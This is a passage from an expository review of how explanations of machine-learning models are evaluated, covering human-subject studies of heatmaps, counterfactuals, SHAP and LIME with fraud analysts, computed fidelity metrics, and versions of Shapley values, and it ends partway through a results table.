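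People can also predict well from a wrong theory. In the earlier version of the toy model, letters from debt collectors nearly always accompanied missed payments but added no points. A volunteer who thought the lender penalised the letters would predict almost every decision correctly but would give an applicant bad advice about what to change. Counterfactual simulation could expose the mistake if the researcher removed the letters and left the missed payments.

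Matarese, Rea and Sciutti (2023), in *How much informative is your XAI?*, proposed counting the rules a person has learned instead. For each feature, the researcher takes the share of its rules that the person knows, weights it by how hard the feature is to understand, and multiplies the total by the model's accuracy:

score = accuracy × Σ weightⱼ × (rules learnedⱼ / rulesⱼ)

Suppose the toy model has one rule per feature, the weights are equal, and the model predicts repayment correctly 80% of the time. Someone who knows the points for missed payments and debt but not for the job scores 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53. This scoring would penalise the volunteer who believed in the letters. But the same knowledge would get a lower score if the model were less accurate, even if the explanation were just as good. Knowing the cut-off also doesn't add to the score, because the cut-off belongs to no single feature.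 The proposal did not include an experiment.

### People could not tell that fidelity was low

After the test, people rated five statements that Baer and colleagues had adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of the people whose heatmaps had 70% overlap and 37% of those whose heatmaps had 55% overlap, although both groups did barely better than guessing. They had also just completed 20 training trials, in which they were wrong about half the time and saw the AI's classification after every prediction.

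This suggests that users can't tell from their own sense of understanding that an explanation has low fidelity. The misplaced heatmaps looked like the accurate ones, and nobody saw both kinds. A refused applicant has even less evidence, since she gets one letter and no training trials. If the letter gives the wrong reasons, she may feel that she understands the decision and see no reason to complain. A lender can't rely on complaints or satisfaction scores to find such errors, so it has to check the letter against the model.

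The ratings fell somewhat as fidelity fell, so a researcher comparing large groups could learn something from them, but they were much less informative about individuals. With perfect heatmaps, the correlations between the five ratings and test accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. At lower fidelity levels, they were mostly close to zero.

Part of this difference is a statistical effect. If everyone guesses on 20 trials, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 0.11. The standard deviations at the two lowest levels were only slightly higher, so there was little real variation in understanding for the ratings to correlate with. The result at 85% is stronger evidence because scores varied much more there, and some people did very well, but most of the ratings were still almost unrelated to accuracy. Even with perfect heatmaps, the ratings were nearly useless for telling apart the 28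 people who scored below 0.8. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that people who rated an explanation more highly made better predictions from it.

People can also misread an accurate explanation without noticing. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scores requests for a higher credit limit. The participants generally understood what an explanation showed. When they wanted information it did not contain, they often made a plausible assumption and treated the resulting conclusion as if it came from the explanation. For example, some used a curve showing how the score changes with one feature to judge how important that feature was. Extra explanations did not reliably correct such mistakes. In a further study with 316 people, a chatbot that pointed out what an explanation could not support, and then supplied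 the missing information, made people significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions.

### How far the heatmap results apply

Baer and colleagues had exact control over fidelity because everything in their experiment was artificial. The rule was simple, whereas most real models combine many features in more complicated ways. Real attribution methods may also make other kinds of error, such as scattering weight over irrelevant features, which could be easier or harder to notice than a shifted heatmap. The experiment tested only heatmaps on line charts.

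It also doesn't establish a passing score for computed metrics. We can't convert a real method's deletion score or faithfulness correlation into a percentage of overlap, so we can't tell whether typical methods are closer to the 100% or the 70% condition.

The simulated AI was also always right, so an accurate explanation of the AI was also accurate about the task. With a real model, an explanation can be accurate about the model but wrong about the task, as happened after the coding mistake in the toy model. People might do worse with an accurate explanation that conflicts with what they know.

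### What a placebo control adds

Everyone in the heatmap experiment received a heatmap, so the results don't show whether a heatmap with 55% overlap is useless or is worse than none because it draws attention to the wrong place. Testing this would require a group that received no explanations or a group that received placebic ones, which Shymanski and colleagues included in their Social Security study.

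Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran an experiment with 796 people. Each person saw ten pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, and chose the model in each pair that they thought would be more accurate on new listings. For each model, the screen showed its prediction for one listing, the error in that prediction, and a bar chart of feature weights. The charts came from SHAP, from one of two simple linear models (ridge and lasso regression), or, as a placebo, from random numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

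| Source of the weights | 19 numerical features | Eight more features, mostly categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

With the larger set of features, people who saw random weights chose correctly 60.2% of the time, although their charts contained no information. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people may have picked the model with the smaller error on the screen, despite instructions not to rely on it. This strategy gives the right answer in six of the ten pairs. SHAP seems to have helped by 19.5 points when compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but by only 9.3 points when compared with the random-weight placebo. People who saw the ridge charts scored 13.5 points lower than those who saw the placebo.

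Even the 9.3 points may not be due to SHAP. The models in the SHAP condition scored 0.65 and 0.29 for accuracy on the test data, while the ridge models scored 0.61 and 0.46, so people in the SHAP condition had a more obvious difference to find. With the smaller set of features, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so there was almost no difference to find. The comparison with random weights is a useful warning about baselines, but the experiment is weak evidence about which explanation method is best.

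Dinu and colleagues also varied how many features the charts showed, from 1 to 19, and found no evidence that this affected people's choices. This counts against assuming that shorter explanations are more useful, at least for novices choosing between models.

### When a simplified task gives a different answer

Forward simulation makes people pay attention to the explanation, because they need it to answer. Someone using the model to make a decision can ignore the explanation and accept or reject the model's output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tests whether results from the simplified task carry over to real decisions.

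The experiments used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether the fat content was above a given percentage. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the simplified task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, other people judged the fat content themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation, and 65 of them also saw both kinds of explanation.

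| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with similar meals | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 0.41 | 0.48 |

A designer who relied on the simplified task would have concluded that the two explanations worked equally well and that users would prefer the similar meals. On the real task, people preferred the ingredient lists, even though they were significantly better at rejecting the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals. Ratings were therefore misleading about both which explanation users would prefer on the real task and which one led to less overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same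 main results.

The evidence against forward simulation itself is weaker. Its scores did not reflect a real difference between the explanations, but they did not rank the wrong one higher. This version of the test also lacked one of Hase and Bansal's safeguards, which is to use equal numbers of right and wrong AI decisions. People knew the true fat content and the AI was usually right, so someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have scored about 0.75, above the actual average of 0.64. A balanced test might have been more sensitive.

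Overall accuracy on the real task was also hard to interpret. People scored 0.46 without the AI, 0.68 with its recommendations alone and 0.74 with recommendations and explanations. Accepting every recommendation would have given 0.75, so people may have gone from 0.68 to 0.74 by accepting more recommendations rather than by judging them better.

Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differed because of mental effort. People found the ingredient lists more demanding when they had to work through them to predict the AI. When they had a decision to make, they may have skipped that work and trusted the AI because its explanation looked competent. In a small follow-up that fits this account, 11 people did the real task while describing their thoughts aloud, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the simplified task.

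## Studies that apply both kinds of measure to the same explanations

Experiments with people are slow, so a computed metric that could predict their results would be useful. To test whether a metric does this, researchers compute it for each explanation in a set, collect human results for the same explanations, and correlate the two. For example, a lender could have a program score the fidelity of 30 refusal letters and ask 20 applicants to rate each letter. If the fidelity scores and the average ratings had a correlation close to 1, the lender could stop collecting ratings.

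A correlation near zero is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on which human result the researchers used. Applicants who rate a letter can't see the model, so they can't judge fidelity directly. After the coding mistake in the toy model, they would probably prefer the false letter. A near-zero correlation between fidelity and ratings is therefore no reason to doubt a fidelity metric. But a near-zero correlation between ratings and a metric like sparsity does count against that metric if researchers use it because they assume people prefer short explanations.

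Performance tests are different because an accurate letter should help people predict the model's next decision. If letters with higher fidelity scores don't help more, the likely reasons are that the metric doesn't measure fidelity well, people can't use the accurate information, or the test is too noisy to show the benefit. Researchers can't substitute ratings for performance here, since Shymanski and colleagues found only a loose relation between the two.

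### Seven metrics and 2,004 sets of ratings

Liedeker and colleagues compared metrics with ratings for counterfactuals from three models. The first model classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, the second predicted heart disease, and the third assigned people to one of seven obesity levels based on their habits and physical condition. They chose 85 of 991 valid counterfactuals to cover the range of metric values: 30 for mushrooms, 30 for obesity and 25 for heart disease.

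Liedeker and colleagues recruited 167 people online, and each person rated 12 counterfactuals, giving 2,004 sets of ratings, or about 24 per counterfactual. Participants answered five questions, on whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers mostly rose and fell together (Cronbach's alpha was 0.88), so the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

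Three of the seven metrics were sparsity, proximity and closeness to the data, as defined earlier. The other four were:

- Diversity: how unrelated the changed features are to each other.
- Oracle score: the probability the model gives to the desired output, multiplied by the probability from a second model.
- Trust score: the changed case's distance from the nearest other class, divided by its distance from its own predicted class.
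- Completeness: the share of the top five features' SHAP values that belongs to the features the counterfactual changes.

In the three-feature toy model, the counterfactual without the missed payments has a completeness of 5/9, and the one that changes the debt and the job has 4/9.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score (0.307), and it accounted for about 9% of the variance. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in absolute value.

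The results differed considerably between datasets. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with several ratings, including overall quality. For obesity, diversity, trust score and completeness had correlations of 0.37 to 0.52. No correlations were significant for heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and richer explanations for obesity.

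Diversity correlated negatively with quality for mushrooms and positively for obesity. Even the weakest correlations in the two ranges, −0.38 and 0.37, are further apart than we would expect by chance from 30 explanations each (p ≈ 0.004). Some of the near-zero overall results may therefore come from opposite correlations that cancel out.

The direction of these preferences is less certain than the contrast between the datasets. On the answer scale, 1 meant "Definitely Yes" and 4 meant "Definitely No", and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing it. Understandability had the lowest average, 1.87, which makes it the best-rated quality on the original scale but the worst-rated on a reversed one. If the correlations also used the original scale, people preferred larger changes for mushrooms, and higher trust scores went with worse ratings. Reversing the scale would change the sign of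 the correlations but not their strength.

Other studies give reasons to doubt that people always prefer small changes. In a survey for *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024), people preferred counterfactuals far from the original case because they seemed to offer a detailed plan of action. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) presents a distance that, unlike ordinary proximity, weights each feature by how hard the individual user thinks it would be to change. In 84% of cases, this distance correctly predicted which counterfactual people preferred.

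### Whether several metrics work better together

Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from every possible combination of the seven metrics, 127 in all, using five kinds of statistical model. They measured success on explanations that the model had not trained on:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is an explanation's rating, ŷᵢ is the predicted rating and ȳ is the average rating. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average. The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, which did best. Liedeker and colleagues show one case in detail, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. The best random forest there reached an R² of 0.33 with three metrics. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

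This is good evidence against building a substitute for ratings from so few examples, but weaker evidence that the metrics contain no useful information in combination. For heart disease, each model trained on 20 explanations and predicted five. A linear regression with seven metrics has to estimate eight numbers from those 20 explanations, so it would often do worse than predicting the average rating, even if the metrics were moderately informative. The 0.33 is also probably too optimistic, because it is the best of 127 attempts.

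Users' ratings are much easier to predict from their other ratings than from computed metrics. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* found that five other ratings explained 58% of the variance in satisfaction, even with feasibility and trust left out. But a favourable impression of an explanation may raise all of a user's ratings of it, including satisfaction.

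### What the study could have missed

With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.5 or more. Liedeker and colleagues argue that this is enough, because a metric would need a strong correlation to replace ratings, and a correlation below 0.3 would have little practical use. This is reasonable for that purpose, but a metric with a true correlation of 0.4 could still help a designer discard the worst explanations before a user study, and this study would often have missed such a correlation. For the heart disease dataset, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.4.

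Small samples also exaggerate the correlations that reach significance. With 30 explanations, only correlations stronger than about 0.36 can be significant, so those reported for mushrooms and obesity are probably stronger than the true ones.

One program generated all the counterfactuals by searching for a changed case close to a typical member of the desired class. This may have made them more alike than counterfactuals from several programs, and a metric that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. For example, if a lender's program always changes exactly one feature, every letter has a sparsity of 1, and applicants' ratings of the letters can't show whether they prefer fewer changes. The quality scores also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on the four-point scale.

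### How unreliable ratings shrink a correlation

Raters often disagree about the same explanation, so its average rating depends partly on who happened to rate it. The reliability of the averages is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between explanations. Unreliable measurements reduce the correlation we can expect to observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of metric × reliability of ratings)

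A metric that gives the same explanation the same score every time has a reliability of 1. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.42. The table shows the effect on a study of 30 explanations with the same true correlation.

| Reliability of the average ratings | Expected correlation | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 95% |
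| 0.75 | 0.52 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 36% |

More raters make the averages more reliable. If ρ is the reliability of one person's ratings, the average of k people has a reliability of:

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With 24 raters, the average rating has a reliability of 0.5 even if ρ is only 0.04. Liedeker and colleagues describe agreement between individuals as low and the reliability of the averages as modest, but they give no figures, so we can't correct their correlations exactly. If the reliability were 0.5, the correction would raise the trust score's correlation from 0.31 to 0.43.

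For the other six metrics, unreliable ratings are unlikely to be hiding a strong relation, because the ratings' reliability would have to be below 0.03 for a true correlation of 0.6 to appear as less than 0.1. A more plausible explanation for the weak correlations is that the metrics and ratings are related in opposite directions in different datasets.

### A much larger set of ratings

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected 633,000 ratings of 21,100 explanations of image classifications. Five people from a group of 24 answered six questions about each explanation. Agreement was high. When raters were asked whether the explanation matched how they would explain the class, individual answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the most common answer. This figure somewhat overstates agreement, because each person's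 answer helps determine which one is most common.

The heatmaps' fidelity scores were almost unrelated to the ratings. The strongest correlation with any question was 0.11 when the metric replaced pixels with black patches, and at most 0.06 in absolute value with ROAD's replacement method. The wording of the questions probably explains these results at least partly. For example, an accurate heatmap for the classifier that recognises cows by the grass would get a low rating. Small samples and noisy ratings can't explain the results.

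Max-sensitivity did better, with correlations as strong as −0.33, so people gave somewhat better ratings to heatmaps that change less when the image changes slightly. Oddly, the link was strongest for questions that people answered from the original image alone. A possible explanation is that stable heatmaps also look tidier.

Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a program to predict the ratings. On new images and explanation methods, its predictions correlated at 0.50 with people's answers when asked whether the explanation matched their own. The ratings are therefore partly predictable from the explanation, although fidelity metrics hardly predict them. But when the researchers generated heatmaps guided only by the predicted rating, the heatmaps began to highlight invented regions and omit others. A developer who replaced fidelity with predicted ratings could therefore end up with explanations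 that people like but that are wrong about the model.

### Early comparisons with performance

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap or similar images. Nguyen and colleagues took 150 correctly labelled photographs from each of two datasets, one of everyday photographs and one of dogs, and compared people's accuracy with three measures of how well the heatmap overlapped a box around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for GradCAM on everyday photographs, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for GradCAM on dogs and for a second heatmap method on both datasets.

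The accuracy figures for individual photographs were very unreliable. The 161 people who saw the everyday photographs gave 4,830 answers across 2,250 combinations of photograph and condition, or about two answers per combination. If people's true accuracy averaged 80% and varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 15 points, two answers per combination would give a reliability of about 0.25, and a true correlation of 0.44 would appear as 0.22.

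The heatmaps also helped people very little, so there was little benefit for the metrics to predict. On everyday photographs, people were right 72.6% of the time with GradCAM, 72.4% with only the label and confidence, and 72.1% with heatmaps from a program that marks the most noticeable object without using the classifier. The metrics measured overlap with the object rather than fidelity, so the weak correlations are also little evidence about fidelity metrics.

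In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested fidelity directly, using forward simulation with 1,150 participants. Participants studied a classifier's outputs for 15 images, with or without heatmaps, then predicted its output for new images without seeing explanations. The researchers calculated a method's usefulness by dividing participants' accuracy after studying its heatmaps by their accuracy after studying without heatmaps.

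In three tasks, people predicted how a classifier would label images. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, and GradCAM raised people's average accuracy in predicting its labels from 62% to 82%. On a task with leaves, plain gradients raised accuracy from 75% to 85%. None of the six methods helped people predict how a third classifier would label two kinds of fox. Heatmaps that did not depend on the classifier gave no clear benefit on any task, so the gains are unlikely to have come merely from having something extra to look at.

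Colin and colleagues used deletion scores to measure fidelity and found a weak, possibly negative, relation between fidelity and usefulness. Some of the least useful methods on the first two tasks had among the best deletion scores. But the analysis has only 18 points, one per method and task, and six of them come from the fox task, where no method helped. With six methods on one task, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant. The results show that deletion scores are not a dependable way to choose a method, but there are too few points to support their suggestion that focusing on fidelity makes explanations less useful.

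The fox task also shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. A heatmap can correctly show that the classifier uses the ears without showing which ear shape it associates with which fox. Across methods and tasks, heatmaps helped less when the regions highlighted for the two classes looked alike. Fidelity can still matter when the rest of the explanation is usable. For example, lowering fidelity alone reduced people's accuracy in the experiment by Baer and colleagues.

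Some performance tests don't measure understanding of the model. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, showed 62 people photographs of happy and angry faces with only the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest. People recognised the emotion best with Guided Backpropagation and worst with plain gradients, while the classifier's accuracy on the same masked photographs gave no stable ranking of the methods. People were identifying the expression rather than predicting the classifier's output. Guided Backpropagation tends to pick out edges, which may make a smile easy to see whether or not the classifier relies on those edges.

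### Three methods compared on metrics, ratings and tests

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, evaluated the same three heatmap methods using user ratings, user performance and computed metrics. The analysis covered 166 graduates in information or communication technology, who each saw heatmaps from one method. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps, estimated how often the classifier was right about that kind of object, and judged which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

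| | GradCAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which the method did best (out of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the methods, and the confidence intervals make a difference of more than about a third of a point unlikely. People estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better with GradCAM than with LIME or Guided Backpropagation. On single photographs, GradCAM was significantly better than LIME but not significantly better than Guided Backpropagation. GradCAM's advantage may come partly from the display. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and Guided Backpropagation's heatmap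 had no photograph behind it.

Kares and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps with better metric scores went with smaller errors in estimating accuracy. The relationship was significant for 12 of 21 combinations of metric and method, but in the expected direction for only five. Better deletion scores went with smaller errors for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, as did greater overlap with the object for GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation. Contrary to expectation, less stable heatmaps went with smaller errors for GradCAM and LIME.

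Two of the seven surprising results are probably due to a reversed scale. Kares and colleagues treat a low sparseness score as a sign of a concise heatmap. But they computed the score with the Quantus software, and Kazmierczak and colleagues, who used the same software, describe a formula that gives more concentrated heatmaps higher scores. If Kares and colleagues' scores follow that formula, concise heatmaps went with smaller errors for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, as expected. Guided Backpropagation would also be best on five metrics instead of four, and GradCAM on one.

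The other significant results should also be read with caution. Kares and colleagues averaged each metric over the three heatmaps for a kind of object, so each method had only 12 different values per metric, however many people took part. Their statistical model accounted for differences between people but not for differences in how hard each kind of object was to judge. If the classifier's accuracy on ostriches were hard to guess, any metric with an unusual value for ostriches could appear to predict people's errors. This could produce significant results in both directions.

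Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit audits, where fidelity matters most, although they call the evidence inconclusive. Its good scores are a poor reason to choose it, because it did badly in the randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues. An auditor should run that test on the network being audited before relying on the method.

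## Fraud analysts working with explanations

An online retailer's model scores each payment for the risk of fraud. Low-risk payments go through, high-risk ones do not, and professional analysts decide the uncertain cases. This work suits experiments on explanations because researchers can use past payments and check each decision against whether the payment turned out to be fraudulent.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three of these analysts real payments in three stages. The analysts first decided on 200 payments using only the payment data, then on 200 using the model's score as well. In the third stage they also saw an explanation, and decided on 300 payments for each of three explanation methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which works only on models built from decision trees. All three methods used the same display, a list of six features,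 colored red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the data alone, 51.0% with the score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations. They took 59.5 seconds per payment with the data alone, 44.6 with the score, and 43.0 to 50.3 with explanations. Jesus and colleagues saw a trade-off between speed and accuracy, with explanations recovering part of the accuracy lost when the score was shown.

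The evidence for that recovery is weak, because the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. The drop when analysts saw the score had a p value of 0.08, significant only at the study's threshold of 0.10. The published percentages imply that 46% of the payments in the first stage were fraudulent and 53% in the second. The analysts approved most payments, so they would have done worse in the second stage even without the score. With equal shares of fraud, the drop would be about 7 points instead of 11. All the analysts went through the stages in the same order, so the effect of the information can't be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue.

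The analysts rated LIME lower than the other methods for helping them decide faster, and they were significantly slower with LIME than with TreeInterpreter. LIME's explanations were repetitive. They used only 34 of the 111 features, and one feature appeared in 90% of the explanations.

### A second experiment, closer to the job

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, on new payments. They made several changes:

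- 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the actual rate, instead of about half.
- Analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
- The main measure was money lost rather than accuracy.
- Two placebo conditions showed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.
- Each condition had 500 payments.
- Analysts rated their confidence in every condition, and gave interviews afterwards.

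The measure of money lost, which they call dollar regret, depends on the value of the payment and the kind of mistake. Suppose an analyst declines an honest customer's $100 purchase. There is an even chance of losing the sale, which costs $50 on average, and a one in ten chance of losing the customer, whose future purchases are worth $300, which costs another $30. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300 once fees, penalties and further fraud attempts are included. As a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

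regret = (0.8 × legitimate value declined + 3 × fraudulent value approved) / (4 × all legitimate value)

These weights came from the retailer's data and from the analysts, and Amarasinghe and colleagues report that other plausible weights gave similar findings.

The table uses the 2021 decisions to show how much the fraud rate and the measure matter. We assume that the analysts would have caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of legitimate payments at the lower fraud rate, and that all payments have equal value.

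| 2021 experiment | Accuracy as reported (%) | Accuracy at 15% fraud (%) | Dollar regret at 15% fraud (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0 | 77.0 | 11.6 |
| Data and score | 51.0 | 72.1 | 13.8 |
| With LIME | 58.6 | 80.5 | 11.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 78.1 | 12.4 |
| With SHAP | 59.7 | 79.5 | 11.5 |
| Approving everything | about 50 | 85.0 | 13.2 |

The three columns lead to different conclusions about the same decisions. Data alone does best in the first, does worse than all the explanations in the second, and roughly ties with LIME and SHAP in the third. Accuracy at the real fraud rate is a particularly poor guide, because an analyst who approved every payment without looking would have the highest score.

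### What the second experiment found

| 2024 experiment | Dollar regret (%) | Accuracy (%) | Frauds caught (%) | Escalated (%) | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 5.9 | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 2.2 | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 3.2 | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 2.8 | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 2.6 | 57.7 |
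| With random features | 9.0 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 1.2 | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 1.6 | 62.2 |

Adding the score raised accuracy significantly but did not clearly reduce regret. It also made the analysts much faster. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for each escalated payment, and fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

Explanations did not improve any measure of the decisions compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by about 16 and 14 seconds. SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw and the placebos were the last, so part of the delay with SHAP may have come from their getting used to the display. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest regret, but its differences from the other methods were not significant.

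These results are stronger evidence against a large benefit from explanations than against a small one. At a 15% fraud rate, 500 payments contain only about 75 frauds, so the share of frauds that analysts caught is uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way in each condition. The fall in that share from 49% with the score to about 39% with explanations could be due to chance or could reflect a real and expensive harm.

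Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion drastically different from the earlier one and write that the 2021 study found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but the 2021 paper reports that the gain was not significant. Neither experiment therefore showed that explanations improve these analysts' decisions beyond what the score does. In the later experiment, the apparent gain of 6 to 9 points in accuracy disappeared, and explanations slowed analysts down, which they had not done before. Because the researchers changed so much at once, nobody can say how much of this difference is due to the fraud rate, the option to escalate or the larger sample.

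*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports a simpler experiment that gives firmer evidence about accuracy, though its participants were 102 undergraduates rather than professionals. For each person a model had classified as a high earner, the students judged whether the classification was correct, first without a SHAP explanation and then with one. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of five points or more. The students' written reflections suggest that they used the explanations. When an explanation looked counterintuitive, they typically adjusted the model's confidence score up or down in their heads.

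### Surer analysts, same decisions

The fraud analysts said they were sure of their decision 12% of the time with the data alone and 24% with the score. Explanations raised the score-only figure by more than ten percentage points. Practice alone probably doesn't explain this increase, because the placebos came last and confidence with them fell back to about the score-only level.

The analysts also gave the placebos very low marks for the quality of the information, even though the payment data and the score were still on the screen. This suggests they could tell real explanations from useless ones. The ratings in the Social Security study by Shymanski and colleagues mostly did not show this ability. But recognising better explanations didn't lead the analysts to make better decisions. Despite their extra confidence, they also did not ask for help at a significantly different rate with explanations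 than with the score alone.

In the interviews, the analysts asked for things that a list of six features does not provide. They wanted context, such as how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, and they wanted the explanation to rearrange the screen so that the relevant data came first.

Studies with professionals still often collect only opinions. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals gave higher ratings to explanations that traced a path of transactions than to lists of features, and the paper concludes that the new explanations are ready for audits. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports a month of live use by three analysts, who said that written explanations reduced the effort of sorting alerts. Both studies are evidence that professionals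 like these explanations, but the analysts in the fraud experiment would also have said that they liked theirs.

### Shapley values and their versions

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives a simple description. Add the players in random order, record how much each one changes the total on joining, and average over all orders. For a model, the players are the features. If v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known, and there are d features, the contribution of feature i is:

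φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], over all sets S without i

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula does not specify how to calculate v(S), which requires a value for every feature outside S. Different ways of choosing these values give different versions of Shapley values.

The debt collectors' letters in the toy credit model show how much two versions can differ. Suppose one applicant in five has missed payments, those applicants and no others have a letter on file, and the lender gives no points for letters. Missed payments add 1 point to an applicant's score on average. They add 5 to the refused applicant's score, which leaves 4 points above the average to divide between the missed payments and the letter.

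The marginal version fills in unknown features from the whole pool, regardless of what is already known. Learning about the letter therefore changes nothing, so the missed payments get 4 points and the letter gets 0. The conditional version fills them in from similar cases. Everyone with the letter has missed payments, so learning about the letter raises the expected contribution to 5. Whichever feature comes first gets all 4 points, so each gets 2 on average.

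The conditional answer would mislead a developer who wants to know what the model uses, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that giving credit to an unused feature can feel unnatural. Someone studying which facts go together with high risk might prefer the conditional answer. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice between the two versions depends on the application.

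### Eight versions compared

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the version matters to people who use the explanation. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews, about 100 each. The cases came from five datasets covering card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and maternal health. For each case, participants saw the model's score, the data and usually a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The version varied at random, and participants didn't know which one they had. Some cases had no explanation.

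The results are odds ratios from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and cases. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the factor by which a condition multiplies those odds. If someone has a 50% chance of reporting strong confidence, the odds are 1, and an odds ratio of 1.58 raises the chance to about 61%. In the table, the ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, while those for clarity are relative to the average across versions.

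| Version | Where values for absent features come from | Deletion (lower is better) | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Always zero | 0.11 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | The average | 0.19 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | Anywhere in the feature's range | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | One real case for all of them | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
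| Joint-marginal | A separate real case for each | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
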